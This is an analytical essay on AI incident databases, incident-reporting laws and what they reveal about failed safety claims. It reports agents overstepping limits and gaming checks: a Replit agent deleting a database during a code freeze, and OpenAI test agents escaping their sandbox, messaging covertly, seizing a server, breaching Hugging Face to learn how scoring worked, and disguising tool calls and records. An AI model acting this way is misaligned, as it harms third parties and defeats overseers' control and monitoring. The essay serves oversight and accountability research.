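The newest collection covers only AI agents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. They searched security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records, the press and existing databases, and required a source and a supporting quotation for every record. The registry distinguishes real harm from demonstrations. It lists EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

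### Labels for causes

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, introduced Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), the AI Incident Database's main system for classifying causes. An annotator labels what the AI system was for, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm. Each label comes with a supporting passage from the report and one of two confidence levels. The database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that probably did.

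In the paper's example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was obviously translation. The annotators identified its method from press reports that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks. To find the cause, they used similar incidents, including gender bias in Google Translate, and expert knowledge of languages with little training data. They settled on limited training data and "distributional bias", which roughly means that the data was skewed.

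That diagnosis is plausible, but the annotators had no access to Facebook's data. The method also lets earlier labels influence later ones, so a mistake can spread from one incident to the next. Twenty translation failures with the same label are therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than twenty separate investigations would be. When Pittaras and McGregor had labeled about 12% of the database, roughly half of their labels were marked only as "potential".

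Even a "known" label doesn't identify a failed claim. The most common label, "generalization failure", covers 68 incidents and means a system coped badly with situations unlike those in its training. Its developer may never have considered those situations, may have assumed they wouldn't arise, or may have drawn too broad a conclusion from tests of other situations. An investigator would recommend something different in each case.

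GMF also covers only a small part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported GMF labels for 188 of more than 750 incidents, about a quarter. Unless annotators have labelled many more since, the share is now about 12%. Labels for the type of risk are much more common, with 948 incidents in the database's five largest risk categories.

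Many incidents fall outside GMF because it covers only technical failures. MIT classifies about half of the AIID's incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake has worked as its designers intended, but a safety claim may still have failed, such as the claim that its filters stop users from imitating real people.

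MIT's classification of causes applies to the whole AIID but is very coarse. It covers whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether they did so on purpose, and whether the harm happened before or after release.

### Six facts needed to name a failed claim

Ezell and colleagues list many records for investigating an agent's behaviour. An investigator needs at least the six facts below to identify a failed claim. The table shows each collection's fields for these facts, based on the comparisons by Agarwal and Nene and by Kumar and colleagues, and on the databases' own pages.

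| Fact | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | No | No, but system name and year of release | No | No | No, but vendor and target |
| Configuration | No, but type of technology where GMF applies | No, but type of technology | Level of autonomy only | No | Partly: autonomy and capabilities |
| Sequence of events | Free text | Free text | Free text | No | Partly: what set it off, who acted and what followed |
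| Safeguards in force | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's earlier safety claim | No | No | No | No | No |
| Test behind that claim | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the five databases has a field for the developer's safety claim or the test behind it. An editor could mention either in a description, but users still couldn't search for all the incidents that contradict a given kind of claim.

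Adding fields to incident databases would help only if someone could fill them in. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for safeguards, but for 390 of its 487 records (80%), the sources contain no information on what happened to the safeguards. Its field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AIID, described this problem in 2024. They distinguish facts unavailable to the public, such as a system's exact configuration, from facts nobody can recover, for example because someone has destroyed the logs. They put causation in the second group because it depends on what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently. That is too pessimistic when a developer still has the model and can replay the event, but it describes a database editor's position well.

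Agarwal and Nene compared the fields of the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC and submitted an incident to each. They found that the two shared only six fields: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Neither held enough detail for a thorough analysis of causes. In an essay on the AIID website, the database's founder writes that efforts to obtain safety data are probably at an impasse, and that companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better.

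### What five entries reveal

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is one of the better-documented cases, with 34 reports linked to it on the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page. Amazon reportedly trained the tool on a decade of CVs, mostly from men, and it learned to penalise CVs that contained the word "women's" or named certain women's colleges. A reader can infer the false assumption that past CVs were a sound guide to future candidates. But the tool was experimental, so Amazon may not yet have claimed that it was fair, and the summary gives no test result that could have supported such a claim.

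A second entry concerns an Australian patient who agreed to let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist. According to the AI Incident Database, the software falsely stated in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The supplier may have expected occasional errors and relied on doctors to correct them. If so, the error may have been within the accepted rate, the true error rate may have been higher than the supplier believed, or the assumption about doctors may have been false. The database has no fields for the supplier's accepted error rate or whether the doctor checked the note, and an investigator would need both to choose between these explanations.

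In a third case, a California police officer reportedly used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The source is a prosecutor's announcement of the officer's guilty plea, so the facts about him are fairly solid. The readers seem to have worked properly. If a safety claim failed, it was probably one about access, such as that officers search the system only for police work or that audits quickly catch those who don't. Another entry describes a police lieutenant in Kansas who used the same company's readers to monitor his estranged wife. The two cases together cast more doubt on such a claim than either does alone.

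The Agent Incident Registry's entry on Replit, a programming platform, comes closest to identifying a specific claim. In July 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without separate approval during a task the user had given it. The freeze was evidently an instruction rather than a technical barrier, since the agent could still delete the database. The claim that the agent obeys such instructions is therefore in doubt. But one deletion would not refute a claim that the agent usually obeys them, so an investigator would need the claim's wording and the test behind it.

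### Inferring causes with language models

Language models can read thousands of reports, so researchers have used them to suggest the causes that editors leave out. Sidhu and colleagues describe an early attempt by Mylius in 2024 to build fault trees from incident reports using language models. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back through the combinations of events that could have produced it. For the false medical record, a model might suggest that the software misheard a word, invented a sentence or mixed up two patients, and that the doctor didn't check the result. All of these fit the press report, so they remain hypotheses until an investigator tests them.

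MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of how well language models classify incidents. Two experts independently classified ten incidents from their reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers. Eight models classified the same incidents. On the questions about causes, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two experts had initially matched each other.

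This result is less impressive than it sounds. One of the three questions about causes is whether the harm occurred before or after release, and the answer is "after" for about 98% of the tracker as a whole, so a program that always gave that answer would score very well on that question. The experts also had to rely only on the reports, so the test measures whether a model reads a report as an expert does. If a report is wrong about the cause, the model and the experts can agree on the wrong answer.

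The reports also leave a lot to judgement. The experts' initial agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models did worst at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts' final answers less often than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' initial agreement on every classification. But MIT developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on others. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

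A better test of causal inference would use incidents that someone later investigated thoroughly. For example, researchers could give a model only the first press reports of the Cruise collision and see whether its suggestions included the false side-impact reading that Exponent found. The model would need to be trained before Exponent's analysis became public, because otherwise the answer might be in its training data.

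### Incidents in companies' securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks, so their filings might supply some of what the databases lack. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 AIID incidents (2019–2026) to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
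|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

When the researchers re-examined the second group, they thought one case, about a General Motors driving-data product, belonged in the first group, which would bring that group to five. To check their search for omissions, they read the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents from the last two groups and found no further disclosures. The general language was often only loosely related to the incident, and it covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved in just 84 of the 278 cases.

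The few incidents that appeared in the filings had mostly cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. The filings reported financial effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise. The small number of disclosed incidents doesn't show that companies broke the law, because they have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

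Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type, which is closer to looking for a prior claim. Companies had done so for 852 of 1,901 incidents (45%). For another 950, the company disclosed the risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

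A warning to investors is not a safety claim. A company that warns that its chatbot may give false answers acknowledges a residual risk but sets no limit on it, so no number of false answers would contradict the warning. A missing warning also does not prove that engineers overlooked the hazard, since the company may have known about it and judged it financially unimportant. Both studies also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues found was linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

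### Why the records can't give failure rates

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent causes seven severe harms in 2 million tasks. A newspaper reports the hospital's lost records, but the other six customers keep quiet. The database lists one harm instead of seven and doesn't include the number of tasks. An outsider can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether the agent stayed within the developer's limit of one harm per million tasks.

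The number of entries also depends on who reports incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents by May 2024, and that the most common sources were large American and British news outlets. Incidents that those outlets don't cover are much less likely to appear.

According to MIT, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while systems that generate images, voices or video came to account for around half of reported incidents. The fall doesn't show that AI has become more reliable, because the share also falls when other kinds of incidents increase. If a database gained 50 robustness failures in each of two years, but deepfakes raised the total number of new incidents from 100 to 250, the share would drop from 50% to 20%.

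The Agent Incident Registry shows how the way people discover incidents can distort a comparison. Among generative AI systems that took an action themselves, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. This gap alone doesn't establish that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous, because the comparison changes when the records are split by how the incident was discovered.

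| How the event came to light | Assistants: records with real harm | Fully autonomous agents: records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or failure in the field | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Researcher's disclosure or demonstration | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Within each group, the two kinds of system look similar. Most records about assistants come from researchers who reported a weakness before anyone exploited it, which accounts for most of the gap. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but these records can't show that it is. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates and show how much the figures depend on individual sources. Of the 336 such records, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 31% without the records from one security researcher's website.

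The registry's second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. The researchers also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

### Finding hazards that an argument missed

One well-documented case is enough to show that a hazard exists, even if nobody knows how many tasks went well. A developer can therefore use the databases to check its safety argument before release. For each incident involving a similar product, it can ask which of its claims would have ruled the event out. If none would have, the argument may be missing a hazard. For example, a company that sells surveillance tools to the police should have a claim about officers who use them to spy on their partners.

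The same exercise works for test suites. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. A developer that relied only on InjecAgent would have no evidence about agents that delete a database unprompted, as Replit's reportedly did. The developer therefore needs a claim about such failures and a different test to support it, although the comparison doesn't show how common they are.

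Repeated incidents at different companies can point to a shared assumption. According to Atherton, investment scams that impersonate trusted people or organisations were the most repetitive theme among the 108 incidents the AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026. Although one such scam could be a single company's lapse, a steady stream of them is a reason for every developer of voice and video generators to re-examine its claims about preventing impersonation.

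The databases can also help an investigator avoid hindsight bias, because they show when a hazard became public knowledge. After the press reported gender bias in Amazon's hiring tool, developers of similar tools could hardly argue that the problem was unforeseeable. If an investigator finds no earlier case, the developer's oversight is easier to excuse, but that is weak evidence because so many incidents go unreported.

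## What reporting rules and company reports disclose

Public databases can't record which claims a developer relied on, because usually only the developer knows. A law could require companies to disclose those claims. So far, legislators have focused far more on finding out about serious incidents than on learning what caused them.

### What triggers a report and what it must contain

The table compares the main rules in the EU and the United States. It draws on the rules and on accounts by Sidhu and colleagues; Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*; and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

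| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | What the report must contain about causes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Likely cause at first, root cause later | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Chain of events and root cause, including failed safeguards | The EU's AI Office |
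| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A brief description | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A brief description | State authorities |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | Root-cause analysis and an after-action report | NIST and two security agencies |

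Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. On the European Commission's template, companies initially have to state only what went wrong with the system and the likely cause. Few companies have to file these reports yet, because the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed until at least December 2027.

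Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for a report that describes the chain of events and analyses the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within 5 days. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

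No other rule comes as close to requiring developers to identify the safety claim that failed, but a developer could still comply without identifying it. For example, the hypothetical coding agent's developer could report that the monitor missed an escape from the sandbox, which would identify a failed safeguard but not A2, the assumption that the monitor works as well on escapes as on other attempts.

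The American state laws require much less. Arnold and Llerena (2026) find in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reports must include little more than the date and a short summary. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an agent breaking out has clearly met the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident.

### The federal practices of October 2026

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

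According to Hoefer, the agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the controls that limit its task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition would probably cover the Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, although officials processed none of them. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

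The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, such as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant. This exclusion may be hard to apply at first, because a developer often has to read the whole transcript to find out whether an agent was following instructions hidden in a web page. Reporting the event first and classifying it later would be safer.

The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen controls before resuming. These steps would give an investigator much of what they need to find a failed claim. But the practices are voluntary, and a root-cause analysis could still end with a software flaw and leave out why the developer thought the software was safe.

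### Whether an incident forces a new safety argument

A developer that discovers a false claim should correct the documents that rely on it. Of these regimes, only the EU's Code has a fairly direct rule requiring this. Its signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses. Signatories may also have to reassess their company-wide safety framework after an incident.

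In California, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. An incident doesn't trigger an earlier review. The federal practices call for better controls, but Hoefer mentions no duty to revise a published framework or risk report.

Even under the Code, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident has undermined its argument. A company that never wrote down the relevant claim could easily conclude that nothing needs updating.

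### The breach of Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested most of these rules. It began during OpenAI's own testing, with the filters that block dangerous hacking switched off, so it is weak evidence about the versions customers use. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. No model has solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible.

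In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents scanning the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

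Hugging Face announced the attack first, on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also told law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't identify the model behind them. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

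### What went to regulators

Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Arnold and Llerena show why the law probably didn't apply. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the only category left was the one for models that deceive their developers. That category requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which they consider the hardest requirement to meet.

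When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later it emerged that many of them had tried to alter their own records. The evidence about deception therefore came only from an investigation that the law had not required. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events in general, arguing that regulators need reports to find out whether deception or increased risk was involved.

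OpenAI notified the EU, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, since the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't clearly cover a hack of this kind. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and requested more information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Fischer and Presta write that the office opened an investigation. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

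Other cases show how much reporting depends on the developer's interpretation of "serious". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it. OpenAI did file one after its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson responded that reports must be precise about planned corrective measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Such a report would tell the Commission what OpenAI plans to change, but not necessarily which claim had led OpenAI to consider the old arrangement safe.

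### Which claims an outsider can judge

OpenAI published no safety argument for these tests. The first four claims below are reconstructions, and OpenAI made the last two after the breach.

| Claim | What the published accounts show | Can an outsider judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet except by approved routes | False by 26 May and again on 8 July | Yes. OpenAI admits it, and Hugging Face suffered the consequences |
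| Agents in separate tests can't communicate | False. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board | Yes. Outside researchers read the messages |
| Staff will notice an escape and stop it in time | False. Staff saw warnings in May, June and early July | Mostly. The dates are public, but the reasons for continuing aren't |
| The repairs of 5 and 6 July made it safe to resume | False within two days | Partly. OpenAI doesn't explain what it checked before resuming |
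| OpenAI's products are much less likely to do this | With a product's usual software and instructions, attacks on systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold | No. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and hasn't published enough to repeat them |
| The monitoring OpenAI now uses would have caught the agents | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | No. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the breach, when it knew what to look for |

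The third claim failed even though OpenAI's security software detected the agents twice before they reached Hugging Face, so better detection alone might not have prevented the breach. The false assumption was that staff would recognise what an alert meant and act on it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Developers should set this kind of rule before the first alert, and an outsider could check whether staff follow it.

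OpenAI also plans to tighten network isolation, widen monitoring and add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its internal incident response plan. It doesn't announce any change to its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Readers can therefore see what OpenAI is repairing, but they have to work out for themselves which of its published claims relied on the old arrangements.

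OpenAI's public account also changed as the investigation continued. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company later disclosed its agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes don't show that public reporting failed, as long as companies date their corrections. Dated versions also help an investigator see what the company believed when it made each decision.

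### What a second account adds

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at the company and published their findings the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack.

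The two accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of starting the message board, but believed that the scoring software would also read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check that the agents were trying to defeat.

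METR's explanation is the better supported of the two, because METR traced the agents' plans through their messages. According to METR, the agents already had the answers and would have kept looking for a way to use them. If so, the developer has to question its assumption that an agent with an impossible task will give up, as well as hiding the answers better. Hiding them better might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers.

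The accounts are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found that in about 7% of transcripts, agents had successfully disguised tool calls by replacing the command they appeared to run with another. All the cases it found were small experiments. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but an investigator relying on the transcripts would need to know which records the agents could change.

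METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. METR's remit didn't cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or what repairs OpenAI planned. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. METR's account therefore supports OpenAI's on what the agents did, but adds almost nothing on the last two claims in the table.

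The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that the researchers couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Using a model from another developer for part of the analysis would have been a useful check.

The choice of records also mattered. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack happened, but it will overstate how many agents took part. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the message board. An investigator should therefore be able to choose the records, or at least the search that selects them.

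### Proposals for better reports

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column applies each one to the Hugging Face breach.

| Recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI would have had to report the takeover of its server that it found on 5 July |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The rules would have applied to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release |
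| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | METR's access wouldn't have depended on an invitation |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to agents | Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | METR might not have had to reconstruct the times of individual actions |
| Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI could have reported its earlier problems at less legal risk |
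| Require repair plans, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would check its promised repairs |

A near-miss rule might not have prevented the breach by itself. If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a report due in 72 hours would have arrived by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. A report due in 15 days could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the breach ended. To prevent the next event, a developer also needs a rule about when it may resume testing.

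Sidhu and colleagues propose their own reporting template as a starting point for a common standard. Their comparison of existing templates shows that a standard would have to define when an incident starts and ends, because the European Commission asks for these dates without formally defining them. For the Hugging Face incident, the start could be the first messages in May, the server takeover in June or the new escape on 8 July. A report that starts in July describes a surprising attack through an unknown flaw and leaves out the several warnings the company had seen since May.

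Existing templates also treat causes differently. The OECD asks in its template whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and allows for failures in the data, the model and the wider system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks in its template for technical documents such as system cards. These would put some of the developer's earlier claims in the same file as the incident, but the developer wouldn't have to identify which claim was false.

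A template could close that gap with two more questions. Which claim or assumption led the developer to expect that the incident wouldn't happen, and where did the developer record it? Does the developer now keep, narrow or withdraw that claim, and which other systems rely on it? OpenAI might have answered on 5 July that it had assumed agents couldn't take over the server, and that every test using the server relied on this assumption. If it had never written the assumption down, the answer "not recorded" would also have been useful.

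Some of these proposals borrow from aviation, where the NTSB investigates accidents independently of both airlines and the FAA. The NTSB can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation must formally respond to its recommendations within 90 days. In AI, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and allow deeper, independent investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independence would let investigators ask about safeguards and training even if the developer preferred not to discuss them, but it doesn't guarantee a good analysis. After the Guam crash, for example, the NTSB made no recommendation about the altitude-warning system.

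### The case against fuller disclosure

Legal liability is the most serious objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. A company that expects to be sued over its report therefore has a strong reason to make it vague. Fischer and Presta doubt that American computer-crime law covers agents acting by themselves, because it requires proof of intentional access. A civil claim for negligence would not require that proof, and OpenAI's entries for 27 June and 5 July would be obvious evidence for one.

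Developers also worry that reporting rules will cover too much or set deadlines that are too short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a flood of minor reports could hide the serious ones. It prefers voluntary channels for most near misses, and cautions that short deadlines can produce unreliable accounts of root causes.

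The point about deadlines is sound, but regulators can ask for a brief notice first and an analysis later. Regulators could also receive too many reports. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted separately, one event would produce 700 reports. Grouping events by the safety claim they call into question would reduce the number of reports and make them more useful.

Voluntary channels are weaker. The Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has led to concrete improvements. A false assumption about a company's own test environment doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general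 public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

Publishing an attack in detail can help other attackers, particularly before companies have repaired the flaws. OpenAI told the server software's maker about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing its technical report. The risk of helping attackers is a reasonable ground for delaying technical details, but not for withholding the fact that a claim about containment was false.

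Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI allowed METR to publish no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained over 100. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of the main model's training. Some of this may have been commercially sensitive, but details of a model's training can also help explain why it misbehaved. An investigator with no stake in the company's success should see the full report even if the public doesn't.

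METR's analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, excluding labor. A large developer can afford this after a serious breach, but nobody could investigate every near miss this thoroughly. Regulators would need to reserve full investigations for the most serious events and for groups of near misses that cast doubt on the same claim.

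### Safe harbours and confidential reports

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems may be necessary. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

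American aviation also offers two kinds of legal protection. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, receives confidential reports and removes names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. After an accident, plaintiffs can't use the NTSB's final report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings.

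The second protection would suit failed safety claims. A court could still see the logs, test results and dates, but not the developer's later analysis of which assumption had been wrong. Victims would lose some useful evidence, so the developer should get the protection only if it reports promptly and preserves its records. The protection shouldn't cover concealment, or a company that resumes the same activity without checking whether its repairs worked. The EU offers little protection. Its template for general-purpose models states that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

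Confidential reporting is a better answer to concerns about security and trade secrets. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so it could test some of the claims that readers of OpenAI's report have to take on trust. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that the Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees and users. These could reveal cases in which staff saw a warning but managers decided it wasn't serious enough to report.

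Keeping the company's name secret is harder. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit anonymous, combined reports. With so few frontier developers, a detailed account would probably identify the company anyway, and a combined total would contain too little detail to trace a claim. METR's experience suggests that relying on company invitations can also affect what gets reported. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

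The failed claim is usually less sensitive than the evidence for it. For example, "A server that supplies software to isolated agents won't let them communicate" reveals no training method and gives an attacker few instructions, but every other developer can learn from it what to check. A regulator could keep the transcripts confidential and publish the claim, along with whether the developer has withdrawn it.
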